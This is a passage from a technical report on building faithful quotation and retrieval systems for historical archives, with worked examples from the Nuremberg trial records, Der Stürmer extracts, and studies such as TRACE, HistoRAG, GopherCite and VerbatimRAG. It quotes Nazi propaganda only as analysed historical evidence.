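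Streicher also asked whether one of the translations was right. Griffith-Jones told him that it did not matter, because his lawyer had copies and could protect his interests. But the English did vary within the trial. In the cross-examination, the passage about the Jews in Russia includes the sentence "They must be utterly exterminated." The tribunal's judgment quotes the same passage, and the Holocaust History Project's *International Military Tribunal "Blue Series," Vol. 1, p. 303*, a web copy of the printed judgment, has "They must be exterminated root and branch." Changing the first version into the second takes four word edits, a drift of 0.8 relative to the first version's five words. Both are official English versions of the same German article, so "the Nuremberg record" is too vague a citation for either.

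The transcript sometimes preserves the German word. Griffith-Jones asked Streicher whether "annihilated" in one article translated *vernichtet*, and whether "extermination" in another translated *Ausrottung*. Streicher disputed what the articles meant, but he did not dispute *vernichtet*, and he replied to the question about *Ausrottung* only by asking about the translation. A system that retrieves one of these quotations should also return the exchange about the German word.

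Speaker labels can also cause misattribution. A transcript puts the speaker's name before each paragraph, but much of what a prosecutor says is quotation. Streicher's 1941 call for "the extermination of that people whose father is the devil" appears under the name of Griffith-Jones, the British prosecutor who quoted it. A program that attributes every sentence to the labelled speaker would attribute Streicher's words to Griffith-Jones.

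The trial record can contain several layers of quotation. In December 1942 Streicher quoted a report in *The Times* on a resolution in which the Board of Deputies of British Jews condemned "unspeakable atrocities committed by Germany and her allies". Griffith-Jones read this aloud in court. If a stored passage begins partway through the quotation, Streicher will seem to be condemning the atrocities himself.

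A system also should not call everything in a trial archive evidence. Harvard's analyst reports that the tribunal rejected most of the documents in several of the books that the former foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, submitted in his defence, but they are still in the collection. Historians also dispute some important documents that prosecutors collected, including the versions of Hitler's speech to his generals in August 1939.

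### Typed sections, single pages and scans

The Avalon Project at Yale offers the trial as typed text. According to the USHMM catalogue, it provides the full text of the tribunal's published multivolume proceedings, along with many related documents. Typed text is easy to search and divide into passages, which makes Avalon attractive for a retrieval system.

The Holocaust History Project, a volunteer group whose site has since closed, was typing up the same volumes in the late 1990s. On its page *Trial of the Major War Criminals before the International Military Tribunal*, last changed in January 1999, the group explained how its version would differ from Avalon's. Avalon separated the text into sections and did not seem to plan on page images. The volunteers kept each printed page separate so that people could cite it easily, and they wanted to put a scan beside the text. They argued that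 this was important because Holocaust deniers refuse to accept any quotation they disagree with.

Readers can use a scan to check whether a website changed the words, though it won't persuade someone who believes that the tribunal forged the documents. They can also use it to find honest mistakes, and the Holocaust History Project's own pages have several. In its *International Military Tribunal "Blue Series," Vol. 2, p. 120*, the heading above the American prosecutor Robert Jackson's opening speech gives the date as "21 Nov. 95", though the year was 1945. The page before the judgment's page on Russia, which survives on PHDN, has "'941" for 1941.

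Other copies of the judgment have similar errors. One on PHDN has "lboyoott" for "boycott", and TracesOfWar, a website about the Second World War, has "devi1", with the numeral one in place of the last letter. A reader can easily correct these, but a keyword search for "boycott" would miss the first. An error that produced another real word, such as "people" for "peoples", would be much harder to notice without a page image to compare.

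Harvard has by far the largest of the three collections. Its library received most of the papers in 1949, began the digitisation project in 1998, and opened the full digitised collection to the public on 20 November 2025, eighty years after the first trial began. Harvard Law Today (2025), the law school's news site, gives 140,000 documents and more than 700,000 pages, while the announcement by Harvard Law School (2025) gives more than 750,000 pages. The two sources may have rounded the same count differently, since *The Nuremberg Trials Project at Harvard Law School* (Haran, 2018) put the number of scanned pages at nearly 750,000.

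The paper collection is larger still, at about a million pages. According to Haran, the 250,000 pages that the staff did not plan to scan were either duplicates or German transcripts and trial documents that had an English translation. This saved a lot of work but left out German pages that a reader would need to check a translation.

Haran reports that the American government's three published series, which run to more than sixty printed volumes, contain less than 10% of the existing trial documents. A system that searches only those volumes could easily miss a genuine document, so finding no match there is weak evidence that a quotation is false.

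The announcement describes Harvard's collection as fully searchable, but adds that most of the material would become searchable by keyword "in the coming weeks". According to the Harvard Law School Library's site, every document has page images and a searchable description. Most transcripts and most prosecution exhibits also have full text, and both are in English. The library doesn't claim full text for defence documents, legal briefs or the evidence files from which prosecutors chose their exhibits. The evidence files alone make up 60% of the collection, by Haran's estimate. A system should assume that it can search only a document's description unless it finds that the document has full text.

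Paul Deschner, the project's technical lead, told Harvard Law Today that searching the descriptions for Hermann Göring would miss a letter that named him if the person who described the letter had not mentioned him. This is still true of documents without full text. If a system finds nothing among them, it should tell the user that it searched the descriptions and could not search the documents' text.

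Deschner considers AI tools very promising for transcribing the remaining images. But he also said that accuracy was extremely important and that the team was still researching dependable ways to find and fix the places where the tools "skip a beat". Finding the errors is probably harder than fixing them, because if nobody knows which pages are wrong, somebody has to compare every page with its image, which is most of the work that the AI was supposed to save. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a model can also replace an illegible word with a plausible one, which is harder to spot than a garbled word like "lboyoott".

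In the announcement, Deschner calls the existing texts highly accurate but gives no error rate. The library advises checking the exact wording against the page image before citing anything, because the typed versions may differ slightly from the originals.

Some differences are larger. In one part of Streicher's testimony, whole lines seem to have dropped out of the Harvard Law School Library's text. It goes straight from "nor economic tasks." to "taking care of the enlightenment", with no capital letter and the start of a question missing. A few lines later a sentence begins with "lectually", presumably the end of "intellectually". A model given this text would probably make it read smoothly, leaving the reader no sign that words were missing.

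### A Stürmer passage from newspaper to citation

On 4 November 1943, *Der Stürmer* printed an article about the disappearance of Europe's Jews. Harvard's entry for the English extract, *Extract from Der Stuermer* (Streicher, 1943), gives its code as PS-1965 and its transcript page as 2514. The one-page text comes from *Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression*, the American government's 1946 collection. Even a perfect match with Harvard's image therefore confirms only the wording of a printed English translation, not that of the German newspaper.

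The extract also leaves out text in two places, each marked by a row of asterisks. One of these omissions falls between the sentence about the Jews and the sentence about Hitler's prophecy.

Harvard's entry has several descriptions above the text, and a system could quote those by mistake. The table of contents of the prosecution's document book summarises the article and puts "the extermination of the Jewish race in Europe" in quotation marks as Hitler's prophecy. Those words are not in the extract, which has the milder claim that the Jews have disappeared. The difference matters to anyone studying how openly the newspaper wrote about the killing.

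Jackson quoted the article in his opening speech on 21 November 1945, seven weeks before Griffith-Jones read from it in court. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's news report *Streicher Described As Thief and Sadist in Evidence Introduced at Nuremberg Trial* then printed the passage as Griffith-Jones had read it. The table shows four of the places where the three English versions differ.

| Part of the passage | Exhibit text at Harvard | Jackson's speech | News report |
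|---|---|---|---|
| The disappearance | "the Jews 'so to speak' have disappeared" | the Jews "have disappeared" | "the Jews have, so to speak, disappeared" |
| The East | "the Jewish 'reservoir' of the East" | "the Jewish 'Reservoir of the East'" | "the Jewish reservoir in the East" |
| The victims of the supposed "plague" | "the peoples of Europe" | "the people of Europe" | "Europe's people" |
| Who made the prophecy | "the Fuehrer of the German people" | Not quoted | "the German people" |

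The last change is the serious one, because the exhibit credits the prophecy to Hitler and the news report credits it to the German people. The report is missing three words, "the Fuehrer of", from a twenty-word sentence, which by itself gives a drift of only 0.15. A typist whose eye skipped from one "the" to the next would make this error, but the words could also have been lost in the courtroom or on the way to the newspaper. The report also joins the two sentences without marking the omission between them.

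The inner quotation marks around "so to speak" may matter too. According to the document-book summary, the article was commenting on a report in a Swiss Jewish weekly, so the marks could mean that Streicher took the phrase from that report, or they could be sarcastic. Jackson started his quotation after the phrase, and the news report kept the phrase but dropped the marks. A string match that ignores punctuation would not detect the missing marks.

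The transcript should show what Griffith-Jones read aloud, but its searchable text is missing important words. A search result from the Harvard Law School Library has "the Jews, so to speak, have Europe, has ceased", which leaves out the references to the disappearance, the reservoir and the plague. Only the image of page 2514 can show what the court's typist recorded.

The newspaper's name is also hard to search for because its spelling varies. It appears as "Steurmer" in this part of the transcript, "Der Sturmer" above the exhibit text, "Der Stuermer" in Harvard's title and *Der Stürmer* in the printed volumes. A keyword search needs to cover all four spellings.

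Avalon's copy of the session comes from the printed proceedings, not the typed transcript that Harvard scanned. A system that quotes Avalon should therefore take the wording from Avalon's page and cite the session of 10 January 1946. Harvard's page number would not help a reader find the passage in the printed proceedings, because the transcript's page numbers run into the thousands, while each printed volume restarts its numbering. The Holocaust History Project could not have supplied the passage in 1999, because the last volume it had finished ended with 8 January.

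For the exhibit text, a system has enough information to give this citation:

Julius Streicher's article "The Jewish New Order" appeared in *Der Stürmer* on 4 November 1943. *Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression* (Washington: US Government Printing Office, 1946) includes an English extract as document 1965-PS, without naming the translator. The Harvard Law School Library item number is 452586. The reading in court is on p. 2514 of the English transcript of the International Military Tribunal, under 10 January 1946.

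The citation has no exhibit number because Harvard's entry gives none for this extract. The entry does mention UK exhibit 372, but that is a longer set of extracts from the article, which the prosecution entered later as PS-1965A. A model processing the page could easily attach 372 to the shorter extract. The longer set is still worth finding because it identifies Streicher as the author and might fill one of the gaps.

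The answer should keep the asterisks or replace them with an ellipsis, and link to the page image. If the system has compared only the typed text, the answer should make that clear. Checking whether Streicher himself put "so to speak" in quotation marks requires looking at the German newspaper.

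## Search systems built for historical archives

Even if an archive holds a perfect text of a speech, a system will misquote it if the search returns a different document. Old collections are hard to search because OCR software has misread some of the words and vocabulary has changed. Answering a single question may also require both a parliamentary transcript and a newspaper. Researchers have recently built and tested search systems for such collections. None of the tests below used Nazi propaganda, but the difficulties are much the same.

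*TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) tests a system of the same name on 3,386 French documents from 1887. The documents come from two Paris newspapers, *Le Gaulois* and *L'Intransigeant*, and the official record of parliamentary debates, and their text contains many OCR errors. The test has 1,752 questions, each with a list of the documents that answer it, and a historian checked that the questions made sense. About half need only one document. The others need several, for example to compare what deputies and journalists said about the same event.

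### How TRACE searches

TRACE uses an ordinary language model to direct standard search tools. Most of the tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model first splits the question into smaller ones, each aimed at one part of the collection. For example, a question about how parliament and the press reacted to a minister's resignation might become one question for the debates and one for each newspaper. The model must leave names in their original language because a translated name would not match the French text.

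For each smaller question, TRACE runs a keyword search and a search by meaning, and adds a search by date if the question gives one. It then merges the ranked lists by giving each document a score:

score = sum of 1 ÷ (60 + rank) over the lists that contain the document

A document in fifth place on both main lists scores 2/65, or about 0.031, while one that comes first on one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. This scoring works well for questions about a topic but less well for quotations. A passage with the user's exact phrase might come first in the keyword search and be missing from the other list, because the rest of it is about something else. A quotation system should therefore also search for the phrase itself. TRACE allows this at the next stage, where one of the available tools searches for an exact string of characters.

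The model then alternates between searching and reviewing the results. It must accept, reject or hold each passage, and it writes a note of up to 120 characters explaining each acceptance. Rejecting a passage does not exclude the rest of the document, which is sensible for a long debate that covers many subjects. The model holds uncertain passages and reviews them again at the end, when it has more evidence. It also passes a short briefing to the next sub-question, and it can change the remaining sub-questions if the briefing shows a gap.

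The final ranking orders documents by how many of the smaller questions the model accepted them for. The model breaks ties by comparing its own acceptance notes, without rereading the documents. This takes little computation, but a short note can leave out what matters most for a quotation. For example, the note "Goebbels on telling a big lie" would describe both his 1941 article and Bytwerk's page of forgeries.

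### What TRACE finds and misses

Bian and colleagues mainly report recall at 10, the share of the correct documents that appear among the first ten results. If a question has two correct documents and only one is in the top ten, its recall is 0.5. TRACE averaged 0.856, and it averaged 0.884 with an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, partly because that model accepted more documents.

| Type of question | Keyword search | Search by meaning | TRACE |
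|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 0.774 | 0.879 | 0.893 |
| Several documents, general | 0.596 | 0.665 | 0.889 |
| Several documents, linked by a name | 0.623 | 0.665 | 0.750 |
| Comparison between sources | 0.180 | 0.302 | 0.674 |
| All questions | 0.643 | 0.734 | 0.856 |

Someone looking for the source of a quotation usually needs one document. On questions of that kind, TRACE did only slightly better than a plain search by meaning, though it tended to rank the right document higher. It also needed about 34 calls to the language model per question, which cost about two cents in total and took nearly three minutes when run one after another. The extra work is useful mainly when a user wants to compare sources, such as a speech and the newspaper reports of it.

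Using both kinds of search is worthwhile even in a simple system, because they return largely different documents. Bian and colleagues compared the top twenty results of each and divided the number of documents on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.19, roughly equivalent to two lists of twenty sharing six documents. Together the two searches found 78.9% of the correct documents, compared with 70.1% for the better one alone.

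Surprisingly, TRACE's searches had returned nearly two thirds of the documents it missed. The model rejected 36.8% of the missed documents as irrelevant, retrieved another 9.3% but never accepted them, and accepted 17.4% but ranked them below tenth place. No search returned the remaining 36.5%.

A system that abstains might report that it has no source for a quotation when it has just rejected the right page. If the user supplied the wording, a string match on all the retrieved passages, including the rejected ones, would catch some of these mistakes with very little compute.

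TRACE also accepted an average of seven documents per question, and only about 39% of them were on the list of correct answers. Some of the others may still have been useful to a historian, but a model that has to quote one particular speech could take the wrong sentence from any of them.

These figures measure how well TRACE finds sources, not how accurately a model quotes them. The test ends with a list of documents, and a correct document may contain several passages of up to a thousand words. A model could still choose the wrong sentence or make mistakes in copying. The recall of 0.856 is therefore closer to an upper limit on exact quotation than an estimate of it.

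TRACE records which search found each document and why the model accepted it. These records should help historians check the results, but Bian and colleagues have not yet tested whether they do. Twenty-four researchers at six institutions have had access to the system since March 2026.

### Searching in the vocabulary of the period

All the TRACE documents are from one year, so the test could not show what happens when vocabulary changes over time. *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) examined this with 102,189 articles that the West German news magazine *Der Spiegel* published between 1950 and 1979. In the early 1950s the magazine often called a computer an *Elektronenhirn* ("electronic brain"). By the 1970s the usual terms were *Computer* and *EDV*, the German abbreviation for electronic data processing.

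They ran searches by meaning with the typical terms of each decade and looked at the fifty most similar passages. The 1970s terms retrieved nothing from the 1950s, although that decade makes up about 24% of the collection. With the 1950s terms, 48% of the results came from the 1950s. Some of this difference is reasonable, since the 1970s list included "minicomputer", which has no real equivalent in 1950, but a search by meaning is supposed to connect different words for the same thing.

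Combining the terms of all three decades made the 1950s as a whole well represented, but the years 1950 to 1954 supplied only 4.2% of the results, against 10.9% of the collection. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann therefore divide the collection into periods of, for example, five years and retrieve the same number of passages from each. They also trained a separate model on the magazine's own text to find related words. For "Computer", it returned *Elektronenhirne*, which occurs only 16 times in the collection.

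Users searching for propaganda face a similar and probably worse problem. They might search for "genocide" or "the Holocaust", while Nazi officials wrote "special treatment", "evacuation" or "final solution". Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann did not test euphemisms, but these seem harder to find than outdated words. "Electronic brain" still describes a computer, but "evacuation" normally means moving people to safety, so a search that relies on that meaning would place it far from killing. A model trained on many history books may have learned the connection, but designers should test this before relying on it.

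The failure would also bias the results. A search of the Nuremberg records for "murder of the Jews" would probably return accurate quotations, but mostly from prosecutors and witnesses, who used plain words, and few from the officials who gave the orders.

To find documents that use euphemisms, the system can search separately for the regime's own terms, using a list compiled by a historian and shown to the user. The list has to include different English translations, since one translator may have written "special treatment" and another "special handling" for *Sonderbehandlung*. Someone still has to read the results, because German officials used "evacuation" both for deporting Jews and for moving children out of bombed cities. When the system quotes a document, it should keep the euphemism and explain it outside the quotation marks.

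Dividing the results by period would also help with searches of the German Propaganda Archive, where a question phrased in the Nazi regime's language could otherwise keep East German texts out of the results.

Even in the right period, the most similar passage is not always the most useful one. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann retrieved 120 passages from readers' letters and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, score how much each revealed about hopes and fears of automation. The correlation between these scores and the similarity scores was only 0.275, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A 1956 text about workers shouting for the efficiency experts to get out scored 9 out of 10 for relevance but had one of the lowest similarity scores, because it expresses the fear of automation in different words.

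The correlation is weak evidence that the model's judgement was better. No historian scored the passages for comparison, and both sets of scores fell within a narrow range, which probably lowered the correlation. The correlation does suggest that designers should not treat a similarity score as the probability that a passage answers the question.

If a search system is supposed to abstain when relevance scores are low, each model needs its own cut-off, preferably set using questions that the archive cannot answer. Four models ranked a set of 30 letters in almost the same order, but Mistral Large never gave a score below 5, even to letters that it described as having no connection to the subject. A rule to abstain below 5 would therefore never take effect with that model.

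Historical vocabulary can also cause problems after a successful search. When models summarised the letters, they took *Rationalisierung* to mean automation or job losses. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann point out that readers in the 1950s also associated it with an industrial movement of the 1920s. Another summary accurately quoted a 1964 letter about a mood of panic but presented it as evidence of growing public fear. In the full letter, the writer was complaining that the magazine had created panic in one article and played it down in another.

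### A violent passage that the answer left out

In *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) on Chinese translations of the diaries that Dutch colonial officials kept at Fort Zeelandia in seventeenth-century Taiwan. History students wrote 173 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each one from the five passages that the search ranked highest.

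One question concerned Taccaran, a local chief whom the Dutch wanted to keep from travelling to Japan. The council had decided to ask a minister who was friendly with Taccaran to persuade him by "sweet" methods, and the question was what this showed about the authorities' attitude. The search ranked the correct diary entry, dated 7 July 1633, first.

GPT-4o correctly described the plan for Taccaran, then concluded that the authorities tended to use non-violent means in such diplomatic matters. But the same entry records a decision to attack Chinese ships with the greatest force, though with as little bloodshed as possible, and to burn those along the coast. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded the answers, deducted a point for the unsupported conclusion.

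Lin and colleagues suggest, based on one example, that GPT-4o may tend to leave out information about violence. Another plausible explanation is that, because the question was about gentle persuasion, the model ignored the parts of the entry about other people and then generalised too far. Asking GPT-4o directly about the plans for the Chinese ships would help to distinguish between the two explanations. GPT-4o was the only model that wrote answers in the study, so this example can't show whether later models do the same.

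The possibility should still be tested properly before anyone uses such a system to quote propaganda, where the violent sentence is often the one that matters. A string match would not detect the omission, but showing the whole passage beside the answer would at least let the reader notice it.

Across all 173 questions, GPT-4o lost an average of 0.68 points per answer for unsupported or irrelevant statements. When Lin and colleagues gave it the correct passages directly, it still lost 0.26.

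A second test used 56 questions on the records of Taiwan's provincial assembly. Adding each document's title, summary and keywords to its text before indexing raised the keyword search's recall in the first five results from 0.21 to 0.48. This is a large gain for little work, and archives often have such descriptions already.

But the same descriptions caused a new kind of mistake. In one answer, GPT-4o took its content from the fifth result, a record of the assembly's first regular session, but named the ninth session, which appeared in the title of the first result. The equivalent error with the Nuremberg records would be citing a correct quotation to the wrong day in court. A program can avoid this by copying the session and date from the same record as the quoted text instead of letting the model write them.

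In another answer, GPT-4o presented assembly members' requests as measures the government had already taken. A system that searches trial records could similarly present a prosecutor's allegation as a finding by the court.

### OCR errors in the search and in the quotation

OCR errors can affect both what a system finds and what it quotes. A keyword search misses a misread word, but a search by meaning may still find the passage if most of the other words are readable. Bian and colleagues argue that combining the two makes TRACE more resistant to OCR errors, which is plausible given how little the results of the two searches overlap. But they ran every system on the same uncorrected text, so their figures do not show how many documents the systems missed because of OCR errors. Measuring that would require running the same questions on a corrected copy.

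*The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates for another collection, the papers of the American president Theodore Roosevelt. It compares transcriptions by five AI systems with existing reference texts. GPT-5 had the lowest average error rate, at 0.124 errors per character, and DeepSeek had the highest, at 0.220. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library uses GPT-4.1, which had a rate of 0.130 but was a better compromise between quality, cost and speed.

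These rates would be too high for most printed newspapers, because the sample included handwriting, which caused most of the errors. The published error rates are also lower for whole words than for characters, which is unusual because one wrong character normally makes the word wrong. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the systems than for predicting the number of errors on a page.

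Wang and colleagues were choosing a transcription system mainly for retrieval, and they point out that imperfect text can still support a search if it keeps the meaning. Exact quotation needs much better text. Suppose that software gets one character in a hundred wrong and the errors fall at random. The chance that a sentence of 100 characters is completely correct is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Most searches would still work at that error rate, but nearly two thirds of such quotations would contain a mistake. The real share would probably be lower, because errors tend to cluster in damaged or badly printed places. Even so, a designer cannot infer from good search results that the text is accurate enough to quote.

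Whether to keep or correct an error in a quotation depends on where it came from. If the newspaper printed a misspelling, it is part of the document, and the quotation should keep it, with "sic" if it might confuse the reader. If the OCR software misread a correctly printed word, correcting the error restores the original wording. Often only the page image can show which happened.

Archivists at the Roosevelt library see the transcription next to the page image and can correct it there. The software keeps the original machine transcription, saves each correction as a new version and notes who made it. Records go into the search index before anyone has reviewed them, which makes the collection available sooner, but a quotation may come from unchecked text. The software marks which records an archivist has reviewed, and a quotation system should show this to the reader.

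If an archivist has checked the passage, the system can quote the corrected version. Otherwise it should quote the OCR text unchanged, tell the user that nobody has checked it, and link to the page image. A model should not repair the text silently, even when the repair seems obvious. If OCR has turned *kein* into *ein*, a model that puts the *k* back is guessing. It can offer the guess separately, marked as a suggestion.

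The string match has to use the corrected version too, or it will reject the right wording. Archivists also need a way to decide which pages to check first, which the Harvard team is still working on for the Nuremberg papers.

### New sentences for Theodore Roosevelt

The Roosevelt library also uses its collection for a purpose other than quotation. In its Talk to TR exhibit, a life-size digital Roosevelt answers visitors' questions aloud in the first person. Nearly 5,000 visitors used it in its first two weeks, in July 2026.

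Wang and colleagues explain how the system handles a question about social media, which did not exist when Roosevelt died in 1919. One model selects a related theme from his lifetime, in this case reaching the public directly, and a suitable story from a catalogue of 108. It also writes a search query, which retrieves passages about his use of the press and the presidency as a "bully pulpit", his term for a position that gets a speaker heard. A second model uses the story and the passages to write a reply in Roosevelt's style, which includes the sentence "In my day the newspapers were my bully pulpit".

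The AI wrote the sentence, using facts and a genuine phrase from the retrieved documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Roosevelt never spoke such words, and visitors to the exhibit see notices that AI generates the answers. The researchers have not measured how faithful the answers are to the historical record.

They contrast the exhibit with New Dimensions in Testimony, in which visitors put questions to recordings of Holocaust survivors. That system searches for the most suitable recorded answer and plays it. It can choose a poor answer, but it can't invent a survivor's words. This also means it has no suitable answer when a visitor asks about something the survivor never discussed.

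Roosevelt also has to start speaking within a few seconds, so the exhibit's safety checks run alongside the conversation and by default do not stop an answer. But a quotation system can make the user wait while it compares the words with the source.

The exhibit displays captions while the figure speaks, so a visitor could photograph a caption and post it as something Roosevelt said. Anyone who then searched his papers would probably find the phrase "bully pulpit", which would make the invented sentence around it look more credible.

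## Systems that copy source text exactly

After a search finds the right page, the system has to reproduce its words in the answer without changing them. Designers have four main ways to do this: train the model to quote, check its quotations afterwards, let it select text that a program then copies, or block any next word that would depart from the source.

### Training a model to quote

The AI company DeepMind built an early system of this kind, called GopherCite. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to give each answer in a fixed format consisting of a claim, the title of a web page and a quotation from that page. They prompted Gopher with a few examples, had people pick out the good answers from tens of thousands, and trained it on about 5,000 of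 the good ones. The model then quoted new material perfectly about 75% of the time.

GopherCite's developers then trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used it to choose the best of up to 64 candidates. Raters judged 80% of the chosen answers both plausible and supported by the quotation on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 67% on questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest predicted scores, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. Both test sets were small, with 115 and 121 questions.

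These percentages measure how often the quotation supports the answer. The raters saw only the quotation and the page title, so they could not have noticed if the next sentence on the page contradicted the quotation.

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A system quoting from a propaganda archive would often make this error, because the documents are full of false statements. Its answers have to present these as claims by Goebbels or Streicher, never as support for a fact.

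Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, tried to improve quotation from memory, without retrieval. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has a model write several answers to each question, ranks them by the share of their 25-character sequences that also occur in Wikipedia, and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked answers. This share rose from 34.9% to 54.5% for Llama 2 7B Chat on Natural Questions, and from 25.7% to 59.2% for a related model that continued Wikipedia articles. The chat model lost less than two points on each of four general tests.

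Much of the gain did not require training. Picking the best of 32 answers from the original chat model gave 50.4%, though generating 32 answers takes far more computing.

Like the drift measure, this one can hide a serious error in a long quotation. If a model writes "never" instead of "always" in an 800-character quotation, the wrong word affects only 29 of the 776 overlapping sequences, and the quotation still scores about 96%. The test also shows only whether a sequence occurs somewhere in Wikipedia, so it gives the reader no article to look up.

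Prompting alone is still unreliable, at least with smaller models. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave three open models the correct text and told them to put quoted words in brackets. On average, 64% to 87% of the bracketed quotations matched the text exactly, depending on the model. The lowest figure on any test was 37%, for Mistral-Nemo answering medical questions. Even a changed space counted as a failure, so some of the misses were probably harmless. Larger models may do better, but training and prompting can only make an exact quotation more likely.

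### Checking the quotation afterwards

A string match can check quotations from any model, because it needs only the finished answer and the source. GopherCite's training included such a check, which penalised the model if its quotation did not match the page, ignoring capitalisation, or if it named a page that was not in the prompt.

The comparison has to tolerate some differences. Signé and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small model that can only mark where an excerpt starts and ends. Even so, about 0.6% of its excerpts failed a strict match, because the software that turned its tokens back into text changed some spaces and punctuation. But a program that ignores punctuation altogether would overlook the missing quotation marks around "so to speak" in the *Stürmer* passage. A better one converts each mark to a standard form and keeps it:

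1. Search the cited document for the quotation exactly as the model wrote it, and stop if it is there.
2. Make working copies of the document and the quotation. In both, turn curly quotation marks into straight ones, reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and rejoin words that a hyphen splits across two lines.
3. Apply a fixed list of spelling variants, so that "Stuermer" matches "Stürmer" and "can not" matches "cannot".
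4. Split the quotation wherever it has an ellipsis or an addition in square brackets.
5. Look for the pieces in the document, in the same order. Allow a gap of up to 50 words at an ellipsis, provided that the speaker does not change, and only a few words at a bracket.
6. If a piece is missing, repeat the search in the other retrieved documents.

The program searches for the exact text first because some brackets and ellipses belong to the source. A translator may have added a note in brackets, for example. A single bracketed letter, as in "[T]he", needs its own rule because the writer has changed only the letter's case. If the first piece of the quotation occurs several times in the document, the program has to try each place before it reports no match.

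The program should also record where each character in the working copy came from, so that it can display the stored text instead of the model's version. The limit of 50 words is arbitrary, and a designer should adjust it after looking at real quotations from the archive.

| Result of the search | What the system shows |
|---|---|
| Exact match | The quotation |
| Match after changes to spacing, marks or spelling | The stored text, in place of the model's version |
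| Match with a gap | The quotation, with the omitted words beside it |
| Match only in another document | The quotation with the corrected source, once the program has checked who is speaking |
| No match | The closest stored sentence, marked as a different wording, or a statement that the system found no source |

If no source text matches a quotation, the system should remove the quotation marks and call the sentence a paraphrase only if a person, or a separate check of the meaning, has confirmed that a retrieved passage makes the same claim. The label is right for a loose rendering of a real sentence, but an invented sentence without quotation marks would look like the system's own summary of the archive.

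Ellipses are the weakest part of the check. The quotation "The truth is … stronger than the lie" matches the poster line, with "always" left out. It would also match if the source had "never" there. The program could easily reject omissions that contain "not", "no" or "never", but it would still accept one that contains "the enemy alleges".

Banning ellipses would also do harm. One example that Menick and colleagues used to prompt Gopher quotes a page that lists Europe's southernmost point twice, once including islands and once for the mainland only. The quotation joins the heading "Mainland Europe" to the correct entry and marks the gap with an ellipsis. Without the heading, a reader could not tell which entry was being quoted.

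Even an exact match shows only that the document contains the words, and the forged Goebbels sentence would pass because Bytwerk's refutation quotes it.

### Selecting text for a program to copy

A system can also copy quotations directly from the source instead of having a language model write them. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes one such system, later known as VerbatimRAG. A language model or a smaller classifier first marks the relevant sentences in the source. A language model then drafts a template for the answer, and the system inserts the marked sentences word for word.

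They entered it in a competition where systems used patients' health records to answer the patients' questions (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025, *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*). It scored 42.01%. The organisers' entry, which used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30.7 (Kadusabe, 2025, *DKITNLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*). The two systems differed in more than their copying, so the gap does not measure the value of exact quotation. The 42.01% score does show that a system can copy every sentence correctly and still do badly on much of the task.

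The template is another weak point because the model writes it. If the model introduces the 1941 sentence with "Goebbels gave his followers this advice", the program will insert "one should lie big, and stick to it" exactly, but the introduction will be false.

*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applies VerbatimRAG to about 114,000 research papers on language technology and focuses on how well different models select text. For the test, the team paired each of 20 artificial search queries with the five passages that the search ranked highest. Team members then marked the words in each passage that answered the query, and found such words in 47 of the 100 pairs.

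The best selector was a classifier with 150 million parameters, trained on examples labelled by a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B. The classifier only marks whether each token belongs in the excerpt, so it cannot change any of them.

Recski and colleagues compared the words each model selected with the words the annotators had marked. Precision is the share of the selected words that the annotators had also marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the model selected. The usual combined score is

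F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Selector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5, the best large model | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, told to select more broadly | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

The small classifier therefore won by selecting less. It missed more than half of the words the annotators wanted, but it was better at leaving out irrelevant passages. It selected nothing from 60 of the 100 passages, compared with only 35 for Mistral Small with the broader instructions.

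One query was for the number of training examples left in hate speech detection after downsampling, in which researchers reduce an oversized category. A retrieved passage described a hate speech dataset in detail but did not mention downsampling. The classifier correctly selected nothing, while several other models selected text about merged labels or the dataset's size. If a search for propaganda retrieved an article on the right subject that did not contain the requested words, a selector that always returns something would present a genuine but irrelevant sentence as the answer.

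These results come from a very small test. The researchers marked the passages themselves and could not properly measure how often they agreed. How much text to keep was also hard to judge. For one query, they cut a 4,700-character passage to one 92-character sentence but kept about three quarters of another passage.

After selection, the software joins two excerpts if the gap between them is 20 characters or less, and it includes the words in the gap. This is meant to tidy up fragments, but it would also restore a "not" that the classifier had skipped mid-sentence, though not a longer phrase such as "our enemies claim that", which has 22 characters.

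*ACL-Verbatim* describes its question answering as "hallucination-free". This is fair if it means that the wording of the excerpts matches the stored text. The software converted the papers from PDF files and replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders, so an excerpt can match the stored text exactly and still lack a formula that is on the printed page. In a digitised archive, OCR errors would also make the stored text differ from the printed page.

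### Blocking words that are not in the source

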